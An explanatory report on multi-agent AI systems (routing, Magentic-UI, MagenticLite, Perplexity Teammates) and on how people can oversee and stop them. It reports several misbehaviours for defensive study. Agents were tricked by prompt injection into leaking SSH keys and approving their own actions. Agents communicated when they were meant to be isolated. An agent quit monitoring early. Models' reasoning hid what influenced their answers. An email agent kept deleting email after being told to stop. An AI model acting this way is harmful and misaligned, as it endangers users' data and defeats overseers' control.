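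Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, arguing that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among comparable frontier models. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* supports a weaker claim. Most differences in score between the harnesses it tested could be due to chance, but each harness failed in its own way with both models. In one harness, for example, agents tended to sit idle until time ran out, so a person supervising it would have to watch for stalled work whichever model it was running.

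### Routing to save money

Mixing models can be worthwhile even without improving the results, if cheaper models handle most of the work. NVIDIA's NeMo Switchyard, new in August 2026, is a free software library for routing an agent's calls among models. One of its routers starts every task on a cheap model. A judge model checks progress after each turn and moves the task to a stronger model if the agent keeps making errors or repeating itself.

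NVIDIA reports a test of this router by LangChain, which makes software for building agents. On 145 tasks such as customer support and investigating technical incidents, the router chose between NVIDIA's small Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Claude Opus 4.8. It sent 7% of calls to Opus. Compared with using only Opus, costs fell by 74% and accuracy fell by about 6 points. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia wants to stop AI costs skyrocketing with its new software router*, the judge accounted for up to 21.2% of the routed version's total cost.

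Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tested a router that chooses a model according to the stage of the work. The router solved 50.6% of the tasks, within 2.8 percentage points of Opus 5 alone. It cost an average of $3.11 per task, about 28% less than Opus 5, and about 24% less per solved task.

NVIDIA claims frontier-level accuracy at nearly one-third of the cost of Opus 4.8 alone. Shivam, in *AI agents are changing how companies choose*, notes that this comes from internal benchmarks, not an independent audit. In *Who Decides Which Model Runs?*, Futurum Group reads NVIDIA's chart as showing that the cost fell from about $180 to $95 when Lightning joined Opus, and to $72 after two more models joined. By those readings, the final cost was 40% of the original, and Lightning, the first cheap model added, provided almost four-fifths of the saving.

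These comparisons don't show how much the routers' choices contributed. Sending the same share of calls to the expensive model at random would also save money, though a good router should be more accurate than random selection. Arize's *How cheap models changed multi-agent economics* cites a separate evaluation of ten routing methods in which several failed to reliably beat the best single model. It describes having a strong model plan for cheaper ones as more promising, and reports Anthropic's finding that Fable 5 directing Sonnet 5 workers on difficult web research achieved 96% of an all-Fable team's score at 46% of the cost. Both models are Anthropic's, so this kind of saving doesn't require several suppliers.

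### Whether the gains will last

Anthropic argues that every component of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks prematurely as its context filled up, so Anthropic's harness periodically started a fresh agent with a written handoff. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had this problem, and the resets became "dead weight", according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*.

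Some other parts of Anthropic's harness for building applications also became less necessary with a newer model. With Opus 4.5, a planner wrote a specification, a second agent built one feature at a time, and a third tested each feature. In one comparison, this harness cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent, but it produced a playable game, while the single agent's game didn't work. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic stopped dividing the work into features, and the model still worked coherently for over two hours. The planner still helped, because the agent built a less ambitious program without it. The tester became unnecessary for easier tasks but still found missing functions in a music program. Anthropic removed the parts one at a time but relied largely on a developer's judgment of the results.

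However, better models don't always need less of a harness, because they make harder tasks possible and a new harness may help with those. Anthropic expects useful harness designs to change rather than disappear. Gao and colleagues found that weaker models usually gained more from a manager, but Opus 5 still gained 7 points.

A second model remains useful as long as it fails on different questions from the first, whereas a planner becomes redundant once the model plans well. When Chen compared groups of similar quality, a diverse group beat repeated samples from one model. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) held the budget fixed and found consistent gains on 13 benchmarks from choosing models that are both accurate and complementary.

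Forecasting is particularly well suited to combining different models, because a system can average their probabilities without deciding which model is right. Suppose two models give an event a 60% and an 80% chance, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, but the squared error of the averaged forecast, 70%, is only 0.09. This benefit grows as the forecasts differ more. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), five samples gave the best results when divided among four models, including one trained specially for forecasting.

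But these gains may shrink too. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, which suggests that a second opinion could help less as models improve. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) favors diverse groups over the strongest individual models, but also finds that shared errors set a limit beyond which adding models doesn't help. And if one company's model becomes much better than the rest, the others are more likely to outvote it when it is right. Anthropic's advice to retest a harness after each model release therefore also applies to the mix of models. The simplest test is to put the new model in every position and see whether the results get worse.

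## Magentic-UI: shared planning, approvals and handing over control

Microsoft Research built Magentic-UI, an open-source system for web tasks, to study what a person can contribute while agents work and how much effort that takes. Most benchmarks measure only what agents achieve unsupervised. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's design and tests, and includes the instructions a model uses to decide when the user must approve an action, a level of detail that companies rarely disclose about their commercial products.

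The user sets the model that powers Magentic-UI's agents, and the system doesn't choose among different companies' models. The published tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini. But the oversight mechanisms are mostly part of the software around the models, so an orchestration layer that uses models from several companies could use them too.

### A loop that includes the user

Magentic-UI grew out of Magentic-One, a team of agents that Microsoft designed to work without human help and released in 2024. Agents working alone can take steps nobody wanted. Mozannar and colleagues mention unapproved purchases and freedom of information requests to government agencies. Magentic-UI keeps Magentic-One's basic structure but makes the user a member of the team.

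An orchestrator directs three agents: WebSurfer operates a browser, Coder writes and runs programs, and FileSurfer finds and reads files. The user is on the same list under the name UserProxy, so the orchestrator can assign a step to her as it would to an agent. Each step of a plan has a title, details and the name of the agent that will do it. For the museum manager's request, the plan might look like this:

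1. WebSurfer: find the three vendors' current prices.
2. Coder: apply those prices to last year's ticket sales.
3. WebSurfer: email the cheapest vendor to ask for a quote.

Once the user accepts the plan, the orchestrator works in cycles. It starts each one by filling in a "progress ledger", which records whether the current step is finished, whether the plan needs to change, and which agent should do what next. If the plan no longer works, the orchestrator writes a new one and asks the user to approve it. For example, if one vendor has taken its prices off the web, the new plan might start by emailing the vendor to ask for them. If the step is finished, the orchestrator moves on to the next, or writes the final answer if none is left. Otherwise it sends the chosen agent its instruction and waits for the reply.

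Magentic-UI runs steps strictly in order, so it wouldn't research the three vendors in parallel the way Anthropic's Research system would. Running them in order is slower, but the manager has to follow only one agent at a time.

The orchestrator decides when to involve the user by reading a short description of the user's role, just as it reads a description of each agent. Under this description, it should ask the user when the task needs clarifying or the team is stuck, but try the other agents before asking for help. The researchers chose this wording by trying out the system, because they had no data on when an interruption would have been worthwhile.

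### Which mechanisms stop the work

| Mechanism | What the user does | Does the work stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan editing | Changes and accepts the plan | Yes, nothing starts until she accepts |
| Interruption and takeover | Pauses the agents or operates their browser | Yes, until she tells them to resume |
| Approval gate | Accepts or rejects a risky action | Yes, until she answers |
| Answer checking | Reviews the result and asks questions | No, the task is already finished |
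| Saved plans | Reuses a plan that worked before | No, apart from accepting the plan |
| Several tasks at once | Switches between tasks | Only in a task that needs her |

Before it writes a plan, the orchestrator asks a question if the request is unclear. Once the plan is written, the user can add, rewrite, delete or reorder steps, or type a comment and have the orchestrator revise it. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a charger for a Microsoft laptop. The plan may be to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the charger officially. She can correct the plan in a few seconds before the run, but if she noticed the mistake afterwards, she would have to start again.

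However, approving a plan leaves many of the agents' actions undecided. On three of the four benchmarks the researchers used, the median plan had only two steps, and WebSurfer can take many actions within one step. Agents often did more than the step described. If the manager approves "find the three vendors' current prices", WebSurfer might fill in a form requesting a sales call, which she did not specifically agree to.

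During the run, the interface shows the agents' browser and previews their actions. A user who sees something wrong can take control immediately by pressing a pause button or clicking in the browser. She can pick a different seat on a shuttle bus, enter her card number or solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors), and then send a message to resume. The interface reminds her to tell the agents what she changed. An agent can also stop and ask her to take over. Perplexity's Teammates similarly lets users take over an agent's whole desktop.

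When the work is done, the user receives the answer with any files and useful links, and can open each step to see the actions taken. She can also ask follow-up questions, and the orchestrator drafts another plan if answering one requires new actions.

A user who expects to repeat a task can have a model turn the trace, including her own messages, into a reusable plan. Microsoft Research's May 2025 launch announcement, *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*, reports that recalling a saved plan can be about three times as fast as generating a new one. The instructions for writing these plans call for as few steps as possible, so the next reviewer sees less detail. The museum could reuse its vendor comparison, but the saved plan would also preserve a poor choice of source unless the manager noticed it.

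The sidebar lists the user's tasks and marks each with a red circle if it needs input, a spinning circle if it is running, or a green check if it is finished. Mozannar and colleagues argue that running many tasks makes even mediocre agents useful, because each can partly finish a task and leave the rest to a person. The limit is then the number of tasks one person can supervise.

### How the approval gate decides

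Magentic-UI's approval gate, called an action guard, combines fixed rules with a model's judgment. The developers put each kind of action in one of three categories. If an action is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, the software asks the user for approval. If it is never irreversible, such as scrolling, the software carries it out without asking. The third category covers actions that may be irreversible, such as clicking a button, which can open a menu or place an order.

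For these uncertain cases, the software sends the proposed action and the task history to a language model, the judge, which answers YES if a person must approve. The judge is instructed to consider whether the action could affect safety, privacy or other people, or be difficult to undo. Its instructions list purchases and emails as needing approval, but not ordinary web searches. It should also answer YES when the case is unclear. So when WebSurfer is about to click "Send" on the museum's email, the judge should stop it.

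The approval gate can interrupt users unnecessarily or let a risky action through. In a study with twelve people, the system asked for approval before adding items to an online shopping cart, which six participants thought unnecessary because the risk was low. In a safety test, researchers told an agent to print the computer's environment variables, which often include secret access keys. The agent printed them, and the published results don't mention it asking for permission first, although it did ask before trying to read private files in three similar tests. No keys leaked because the sandbox didn't contain any.

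The judge's instructions may contribute to such inconsistencies. They require approval for code that creates files the user hasn't approved, but they also list "creating or opening files" as harmless, so the same action could fall under either rule.

Even a fairly accurate judge will send mostly unnecessary requests if risky actions are rare. Suppose it reviews 200 clicks in a task, four of which need approval. If it catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, the user will receive about 23 requests, 20 of them unnecessary. The judge will also miss a risky action in nearly one task in five. A more cautious judge would miss fewer risky actions but send more requests, and people who receive too many may stop reading them.

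Users can require approval for every action, or give the agents a list of permitted websites, so that any other site needs explicit consent. But they can only accept or reject an action. Four participants wanted a third option, and three disliked having to approve plan changes they had just requested.

The fixed rules pass Macedo's test, since they work whether or not the model cooperates. The judge is a weaker control because it is itself a model, and the history it reads may include text from a hostile website.

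### Benchmarks with the user removed

The researchers first tested Magentic-UI without a user and had the software approve every plan and action automatically. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Benchmark | Magentic-UI | Another system | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (questions that need web searches, files or code) | 42.5 | 80.0 (Su Zero Ultra) | 92.0 |
| AssistantBench (long web searches) | 27.6 | 28.3 (tt_api_1) | Not given |
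| WebVoyager (tasks on 15 live websites) | 82.2 | 89.1 (Browser Use) | Not given |
| WebGames (browser puzzles) | 45.5 | 43.1 (Proxy) | 95.7 |

The first three scores came from runs with o4-mini. The results table also lists the WebGames score under o4-mini, but according to a note beneath it, the agents ran on GPT-4o. All the tests date from April and May 2025, and current models would probably score higher.

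Only GAIA and AssistantBench tested the whole team. The researchers ran WebSurfer alone on WebVoyager, and only WebSurfer and FileSurfer on WebGames. Magentic-UI's good results on those two benchmarks show that it had a capable browser agent, but they provide little evidence about its orchestration. On GAIA and AssistantBench it performed about as well as Magentic-One, so making the system more interactive apparently did not harm its performance when it worked without a user.

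On WebVoyager, the median successful run took 114 seconds and the median failed run took 237. Someone supervising several tasks could therefore start by checking any that have run much longer than similar ones.

### A language model in the user's place

To test whether human help would improve the results, Mozannar and colleagues had a language model play the user on 162 GAIA questions. The agents ran on GPT-4o. One simulated user ran on o4-mini, a stronger model, and the other ran on GPT-4o but could read the human-written solution to each question. Both could comment on plans and help when the agents asked, and they supplied an answer if the agents produced none.

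| Simulated user | Correct answers | Tasks in which agents asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | None |
| o4-mini | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o with the written solution | 51.9% | 10% |

The researchers conclude that even light human involvement could improve performance, but the agents' requests for help can't explain most of the gain. With the better-informed user, correct answers rose from 49 to 84, while the agents asked for help in only about 16 tasks. Even if every request had turned a failure into a success, about 19 of the 35 additional correct answers would need another explanation.

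Comments on the plans probably explain some of them. The simulated user also gave the final answer itself in 18% of tasks (about 29), and its written solutions often contain the correct answer. The researchers had instructed the user to guide the agents without revealing the answer, but found that it still did so in 6% of the tasks that the agents answered themselves. They don't report how many of the user's own answers were correct. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a user who already knew the answer. The o4-mini user had no written solutions, so its 12-point gain is better evidence that feedback helps, though the gain is partly due to adding a stronger model.

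The low rate of help requests also understates a person's work, because she would have to read the plans too. A simulated user reads everything and replies at once, so tests with one can't show how long a person would need, whether she would notice a mistake, or what happens if the agents get stuck while she is in a meeting. Mozannar and colleagues argue that real users would help at least as much as a simulated one, because they can intervene at any time instead of waiting to be asked. But people also overlook errors and give wrong advice, so the benefit could be smaller.

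### Twelve people with three tasks each

The researchers then watched twelve people use Magentic-UI in one-hour sessions. All knew something about agents, but none had used this system. Each ran three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, collecting a website's tuna appetizers in a spreadsheet, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

Magentic-UI scored 74.6 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Nine participants found it easy to use, but only five wanted to use it frequently. Eight complained that it was slow. Plan editing was popular, and seven people used it to add personal preferences, but three said the agents didn't take their changes into account. Some found the agents' explanations too long, and two returned to a task and had trouble working out what had happened. Four wanted to be able to correct an earlier step and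 rerun the task from there.

People differed greatly in how carefully they checked the results. One reviewed the code and every screenshot, while another only glanced at the answers as they appeared. A third noticed the agents had found five of six recipes and decided this was good enough. Another saw that the aquarium prices came from an unofficial website, remarked that this defeated the point, and trusted the result anyway.

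The participant who accepted the unofficial prices also felt confident running several tasks in the background, because the system seemed to have so many safeguards. The approval gate protects against unwanted actions, such as a purchase, but does not check whether a price is correct, so the museum's manager could approve every risky action sensibly and still choose the wrong vendor.

The study reveals problems with the interface, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show whether Magentic-UI saves time or makes work more accurate. The researchers say that measuring productivity would require long-term trials with and without the system.

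### Hostile instructions in web pages

An agent reads web pages and the user's request as parts of the same prompt, so it may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a page. Security researchers call this prompt injection. One Magentic-UI test page included a notice that AI models had to decode the page before summarizing it, using instructions in a certain file. The file was the user's private SSH key, which can give access to other computers.

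The researchers wrote 24 hostile scenarios. Twelve used prompt injection, seven used deception such as fake browser updates, and four directly requested something risky. In the last one, the agent was told to open its own control page and approve its own actions. None of the attacks succeeded against Magentic-UI's normal settings.

In three of the twelve injection tests, the agents ignored the hidden instructions. In the other nine, the orchestrator wrote a new plan and waited for the user to approve it. If the user had approved a harmful plan, the sandbox should still have limited the damage, since it contained no private keys and its browser wasn't logged in to any accounts.

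The team also switched off the protections and tested the system with GPT-4o. Deception still failed, but prompt injection could make the agents send out private keys, create a new access key for a GitHub account and search email for one-time login codes. It could also make them log in to Magentic-UI's interface and approve their own actions, so the normal version blocks them from that page.

These tests show that the agents need protection, but not how much each safeguard contributes, because the researchers describe switching all the safeguards off together. The researchers got past the unprotected version by varying the wording of their attack. Real attackers would try the same against the protected version, and 24 scenarios can't rule out that some wording would work.

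Logging in weakens the protection further. WebSurfer can't send the museum's email from the manager's account unless she first logs in to it in the agents' browser. A malicious vendor page could then direct the agents to her inbox, and she would depend on the agents to ignore those instructions, or on her list of permitted websites or the approval gate to stop them. Mozannar and colleagues advise against logging in to websites through the agents. They also warn that the company supplying the model receives screenshots of the browser, including anything the user types into it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, says that agent security involves trade-offs with usability. Here, it would be safer for the manager to have the agents draft the email and then send it herself.

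### Tasks that mostly consist of waiting

An agent asked to watch for a vendor's reply may give up after a few attempts, or check so often that it fills its context window. In October 2025, Microsoft Research added a feature called SentinelStep for such tasks. *Tell me when* describes the three parts of a monitoring step: the actions to repeat, the interval between checks, and the condition for stopping. The museum's plan might be to check the inbox every two hours until the vendor replies. The user can edit all three parts before the run. The system may then adjust the interval, and it starts each check from the agent's saved state so that the context doesn't keep growing.

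In tests on simulated websites, SentinelStep raised the success rate from 5.6% to 33.3% on one-hour tasks and from 5.6% to 38.9% on two-hour tasks. These percentages match 1, 6 and 7 successes out of 18, so the sample may have been small. Most of these tasks still failed, so a user who needs to know about an event cannot rely on the agent alone.

*SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for an agent to wait during 100 simulated tasks. With timed sleep, the agent slept for a set time before looking at the page again. With page checks, software compared the page with its earlier text every second and called the model only when something new appeared. On tasks lasting up to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 56 tasks with timed sleep and 69 with page checks. The median cost was $4.65 with timed sleep and $0.48 with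 page checks.

In 20 of the tasks, the event never happened and the agent had to keep watching until the end. In the standard ten-minute version, GPT-5.4 passed only 70% of these tasks with the sleep tool. It sometimes stopped watching early to report that it had found nothing. A user who reads such a message should check whether the agent is still watching.

Monitoring can also conflict with approval gates. If an agent waits overnight for concert tickets and the gate stops it at the payment page, the tickets may sell out before the user wakes up. The user could authorize the purchase in advance up to a certain price, but would then give up the final check. SentinelBench doesn't yet test cases where the opportunity disappears if the agent waits.

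### MagenticLite: smaller models and a different gate

In May 2026, Microsoft released MagenticLite, a successor to Magentic-UI that replaces frontier models with much smaller ones. Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* describes a 14-billion-parameter model, MagenticBrain, that plans the work, writes code and delegates browser tasks to Fara1.5, a model whose recommended version has 9 billion parameters. Both models are based on Alibaba's Qwen. Microsoft trained MagenticBrain inside the MagenticLite harness, which avoids the mismatch that can arise when an orchestration layer combines models trained in other companies' harnesses.

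Models of this size can run on the user's own computer, so screenshots need not go to an outside company. But Microsoft's installation page, *MagenticLite*, explains that users have to connect the software to a model themselves. If they choose one on a remote server, the screenshots leave their computer. The older Magentic-UI, designed for frontier models, is still available, according to the same page.

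MagenticLite plans one step at a time, which makes it easier to change course but gives the user less to review before the work begins. According to the announcement, users can still see the agents' reasoning and actions, take over, and give approval at critical points. The announcement doesn't mention plan editing, but Microsoft's product page *Magentic-UI*, which describes a version with small models, still lists shared planning as a feature.

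The approval gate now relies more on the model that does the work. The harness detects risky code actions, but in the browser Fara1.5 watches for critical points such as payments and logins. *Fara-1.5* (2026) says that Microsoft trained the model to stop and ask when it lacks information, when the task is ambiguous, or before an irreversible action that the user hasn't authorized. After experience with an earlier model, Microsoft adjusted these stops so that they would no longer block useful work such as filling in forms. The announcement gives no figures for how often Fara1.5 stops needlessly or fails to stop when it should.

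A user has to be watching the agent to stop it in time. If Fara1.5 fails to recognize that clicking "Send" needs approval, there may be no separate judge to catch the mistake, and the museum's email could go out before the manager has read it.

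## Perplexity Teammates: an agent desktop that people can watch and take over

Perplexity's Teammates are agents that keep working after the user leaves, each on a cloud computer with its own desktop. Users can open that desktop to watch the agent or take control themselves. In Magentic-UI, by contrast, the user starts a task and follows it in one browser. Perplexity launched Teammates, which runs on Perplexity Computer, around 5 November 2026 as a research preview for individual subscribers to its Max plan.

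### A standing job

Free Press Journal reports that a Teammate can have a role, a standing brief and rules for when to involve the user. Each Teammate keeps one persistent thread in the app's sidebar. For example, once the museum has bought its ticketing system, the manager could have a Teammate watch the vendor's fees and compare each monthly bill with the contract.

Sugue (2026), in *Perplexity launches Teammates AI agents for Max users*, reports that a Teammate given a broad goal divides the work and starts further agents, each on its own computer, for the parts that can run at the same time. It then collects and checks the results, and may continue to monitor the project. Teammates can also manage other Teammates and bring in new ones, according to Engadget's *Perplexity's 'teammates' are the company's AI agents for daily work tasks*.

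The rules for involving the user matter more here than in a short task, because she may not look at the thread for hours. Releasebot's *Perplexity Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the company's announcements, gives two examples. One Teammate drafts replies to customers but has to check with the user before any refund. Another tracks competitors and flags "anything important right away". Software could detect and block a refund, but the agent has to judge what is important. In an example from *Perplexity Teammates Work Overnight, Costing $200 Monthly* (Cross, 2026), the agent calls for help if it can't isolate a fault within 15 minutes, a rule that a simple timer could enforce.

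It is unclear whether Perplexity's software enforces any of these rules as approval gates or only includes them in the model's instructions. Perplexity says that Computer's scheduled automations can pause for review before consequential actions, but the announcement doesn't list those actions. As with Computer itself, the manager should test each rule on a harmless case first.

New Teammates use Claude Opus 5.5 by default, and any agents they start use the same model unless the user specifies another. When a Teammate checks its subagents' work, it is therefore usually checking the output of its own model, and it is likely to miss the same errors they did. Users can assign different models to different tasks, and using a different model for the final check would probably catch more errors.

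### Looking in, redirecting and taking over

The thread shows what a Teammate is doing and what it has finished. In the thread, the user can ask for a status update, add work or tell the agent to switch tasks, and Perplexity notifies her when the agent needs a decision. She can also take over the desktop and steer the work directly. This is useful on websites that have no connector (a link that lets software use a service without opening its pages), because the agent must click and type on those sites as a person would.

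Most of these actions don't clearly stop the work. Opening the thread or the desktop presumably leaves the agent running. In Computer, the user can ask about a task in a side chat, which uses a snapshot while the main work continues. An ordinary message reaches Computer while it is working, but the agent still has to read it and act on it. Since November, users have also been able to hold messages until Computer finishes its current turn. With this setting on, a user who types "stop" would have to press "Send now", or the message would wait until the turn ended. Releasebot lists these features for Computer and doesn't say whether Teammates handles messages the same way.

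Taking over is the user action most likely to pause the agent, as it does in Magentic-UI, but Sugue, who summarizes Perplexity's documentation, doesn't say whether it pauses a Teammate. Even if the agent stops using its mouse when the user takes over, it may have other agents working on other computers. Closing the browser tab doesn't stop a Teammate, because Perplexity designed it to keep working.

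Only the owner can see a Teammate's chat unless she shares it, and a shared chat is read-only for everyone else. Colleagues can still work with a Teammate in the Slack channels it monitors. Suppose the Teammate posts a wrong fee in Slack while the museum's manager is on a plane. The bookkeeper can reply to the agent there, but he can't redirect it from the shared chat, and he may have no way to take over its desktop.

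### Dots and Duet

OpenAI launched a similar product, Dots, on 29 September 2026. It runs on GPT-6 Astra, and each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can reach more than 4,000 apps. Hall writes in *Perplexity brings AI agents feature called Teammates to the Mac* that Dots uses a single chat, while Teammates supports several separate agents. Separate threads make it easier to tell which agent did what, though the user has to look in more than one place.

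Anthropic's Duet, which opened to a waitlist in the United States in October, is a standalone app for professionals and small-business owners. It gives users a daily briefing and checks their connected accounts every few hours. Anthropic has said Duet can misjudge urgency. Any agent that decides when to interrupt someone has this weakness, so a rule such as "flag anything important" will sometimes fail.

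OpenAI takes a different approach with ChatGPT agent, a separate product from Dots. According to OpenAI, the agent asks for confirmation before high-impact actions and has a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise it on certain sites. The company warns that these measures don't eliminate all risks. Rules like these keep a person present for the agent's riskiest work, but they would defeat the purpose of an agent meant to work overnight.

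### What a desktop view shows and what it misses

A live desktop is easy to understand because it looks like any other computer. If the agent has opened the price list for theaters instead of museums, the manager can see the mistake at a glance, while in a trace it might be one web address among hundreds of lines of text. But a desktop displays only what happens in its own windows. The table applies this to the museum's work.

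| What the agent does | What its desktop shows | What else the manager needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the vendor's fees in the browser | The page, as the agent scrolls | Nothing, if she is watching |
| Edits the cost spreadsheet in a window | The file and the changed cells | The earlier version, to compare |
| Sends an email through a Gmail connector | Possibly nothing | A log of tool calls |
| Starts three more agents | Nothing of their work | Their desktops or traces |
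| Gets a message from another Teammate | Possibly nothing | A log of messages |
| Concludes that the bill is correct | The finished report | The calculation |

The actions that affect other people are often the hardest to see. Teammates use the plugins and permissions the user has already set up, so if Gmail is connected, an agent can send an email without opening a window. A person watching the desktop might see the agent reading a web page at that moment and assume it was doing nothing else.

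Parallel work causes a similar problem. If a Teammate starts three agents on three computers, a manager watching the Teammate's own desktop sees only one of four workplaces. She could switch between them, if the interface allows it, but she would miss what happened on the others while she watched one.

Teammates in the same project can also message each other when new information arrives. Suppose one of them misreads a fee and passes the error to another, which then drafts a complaint to the vendor. The second agent's desktop would show the complaint but might not show the message that led to it. A supervisor also can't assume that agents communicate only where their designers intended. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI agents had communicated with one another when they were supposed to be isolated.

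An event list covers some of these gaps because it can include actions that never appear on a screen, such as an email sent in the background. Mission Control, which Amazon's cloud company, AWS, offers for supervising agents, groups their activity into runs. The user can view live events, pause or cancel a run, and review the events of all its subtasks after it ends. An event list is harder to read than a desktop, so a supervisor would ideally have both. Individual subscribers don't get Perplexity's audit logs, so Teammates users must rely on the thread, the desktop and whatever records those two keep.

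### Plans and stated reasons

A displayed plan lets a manager check the agent's actions against it. If the plan is to compare fees and the desktop shows the agent changing payment settings, the manager knows without an explanation that something is wrong. This works only if the plan is specific. "Handle the vendor's bill" could mean checking, disputing or paying it.

The Teammate's stated reasons are harder to check. Suppose it recommends renewing a vendor's contract because the vendor's fees are the lowest. The manager can verify the fees, but not whether they led to the recommendation. The model may have recommended this vendor because its page came first in the search results, and cited the fees because people usually give such reasons.

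A user may also see only a summary of the model's reasoning, as in Codex. The summary can leave out a step, and even the full reasoning text can leave out something that influenced the answer.

Anthropic's researchers tested how often this happens in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and a complete account of its reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so current models may have quite different rates. But the problem remains as long as training rewards a model for its answers and not for accurately describing how it reached them.

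Displayed reasoning is therefore more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If the text mentions deleting old invoices to save space, the manager has good reason to step in, but she can't conclude that the Teammate won't delete anything just because the text never mentions deletion. She can also test a stated reason. If the Teammate says it recommends a vendor for its low fees, she can raise those fees in a copy of the spreadsheet and ask again. If it still recommends that vendor, low fees were not the reason.

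### How far an agent gets between checks

Even a perfect view is useful only when someone looks at it. Suppose an agent takes r actions a minute and a person checks it every T minutes. If a mistake is equally likely at any time t between two checks, the agent continues for T − t minutes before the next one. The average number of actions in that time is

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ r(T − t) dt = rT/2

An agent that takes four actions a minute and is checked every half hour will complete an average of 60 actions between a mistake and the next check, and at most 120. If three other agents rely on the same mistaken fee and work at the same rate, the group will complete an average of 240 actions.

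The calculation assumes that the person notices the mistake at the first opportunity. If each check catches it with probability d, she misses it (1 − d)/d times on average before she catches it, and the expected number of actions becomes

rT(1/d − 1/2)

When d is one half, this comes to 180 actions in the example, three times as many as before.

The more agents a person supervises, the longer each one goes between checks. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, expects organizations eventually to have hundreds of Teammates for each employee. Someone who spends two minutes on each of 200 agents needs 400 minutes, or most of a working day, to get back to the first. The average time between a mistake and the next check would then be 200 minutes. An agent that takes four actions a minute would complete 800 actions in that time, while one that mostly waits for something to happen and acts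 once every ten minutes would complete 20.

Notifications shorten the delay only for problems the agent detects. A Teammate will ask for help if it can't log in, but misreading the contract won't trigger a request unless it detects the mistake. Checking more often helps with both kinds of problem, but it takes up the time the agent was supposed to save.

### Why undoing matters more than watching

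The cost of those actions depends mostly on whether someone can reverse them. Let q be the share of actions that can't be reversed, h the average harm from each of these, and u the cost of undoing any other action. The expected cost of a mistake is then

(rT/2)[qh + (1 − q)u]

Suppose the agent takes 60 actions after the mistake, 5% of them are irreversible and cost $100 each, and undoing any other action costs $1. The mistake then costs 60 × ($5 + $0.95) = $357. Checking twice as often halves this to $178.50. The manager could instead keep the half-hourly checks and make every action reversible, for example by having the agent save emails as drafts. This would reduce the cost to 60 × $1 = $60. She would have to check about every five minutes to get the same result by watching alone.

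Some of the work Perplexity suggests for Teammates is reversible by design. A Teammate can submit its changes to a program as a pull request, a proposal that takes effect only after someone accepts it. Perplexity also suggests having a Teammate run advertising campaigns, where money spent on a bad advertisement can't be recovered. Checking every half hour may be enough for the programming work but far too infrequent for the advertising.

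Reversibility also has limits that the formula leaves out. Later actions may build on a mistaken one, so correcting a fee means correcting every report that used it. Many services offer an undo for only a limited time. Gmail normally keeps deleted messages in its trash for 30 days. And nobody can reverse a disclosure. If the Teammate emails last year's ticket sales to a vendor, the museum can't make the vendor forget them. The agent should need approval before such an action, however often the manager looks at its desktop.

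### The inbox that OpenClaw emptied

The OpenClaw case from February 2026 shows that watching an agent may not help. Meta researcher Summer Yue was running OpenClaw on a Mac Mini at home. She wrote on X that she had told it to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval. This had worked well on a small test inbox, she wrote, but her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its history, lost her instruction, and began deleting her email.

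Yue sent messages telling the agent to stop, but it kept deleting. VentureBeat quotes her account of running to the Mac Mini "like I was diffusing a bomb". She understood the problem and reacted quickly, so a better view or more frequent checks would not have helped much.

Her request to wait for approval and her later messages both failed because they were text for the model to read. The deletions stopped only once she reached the machine. An approval gate outside the model would have blocked the first deletion even if the agent had lost her instruction.

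Long-running agents have to condense their history regularly, so a Teammate's standing brief could be at risk in the same way. In November, Perplexity began condensing long Computer conversations in the background, which it says cut the pauses by 94%. This also removes a visible sign that a summary has replaced earlier messages. Perplexity could protect each brief by storing it outside the conversation and adding it to every prompt, as Anthropic's Research system did with its plans. Until the manager knows whether Perplexity does this, she could occasionally ask a Teammate to repeat its rules. A correct answer would show that the rules are still in its context, but not that it will follow them.

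A Teammate runs in Perplexity's cloud, so its owner can't stop it by switching off the machine, as she could with an agent on a local computer. She has to rely on the controls that Perplexity provides or cut off the agent's access to other services, for example by revoking its permission in her Google account.

### What a stop control needs

A stop control has to reach every agent working on the task. If the manager stops a Teammate that has started three others, each on its own computer, those three may keep running. The software therefore has to record which agent started which. It should block new agents before stopping the existing ones, because an agent could otherwise start another before the stop command reaches it. It also has to cancel scheduled work and queued messages, or the Teammate could resume the next morning. Teammates that manage other Teammates complicate this, since one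 of them may also be working on an unrelated job that should continue.

The control also has to work without the agent's cooperation. This is Macedo's test again, and it rules out any control that only sends the model a message. Shutting down the virtual machine and revoking the agent's credentials both pass. Revoking credentials works even if the user doesn't know how many agents are running, provided they all use the same permission. Taking over the desktop is less reliable because the agent may be able to continue through connectors while the user controls its mouse.

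Spending limits also stop an agent without its cooperation, but usually too late. An agent can delete an inbox long before it reaches the Max plan's monthly cap. Perplexity gives Max subscribers free Teammate usage for a promotional period, during which the cap may not apply.

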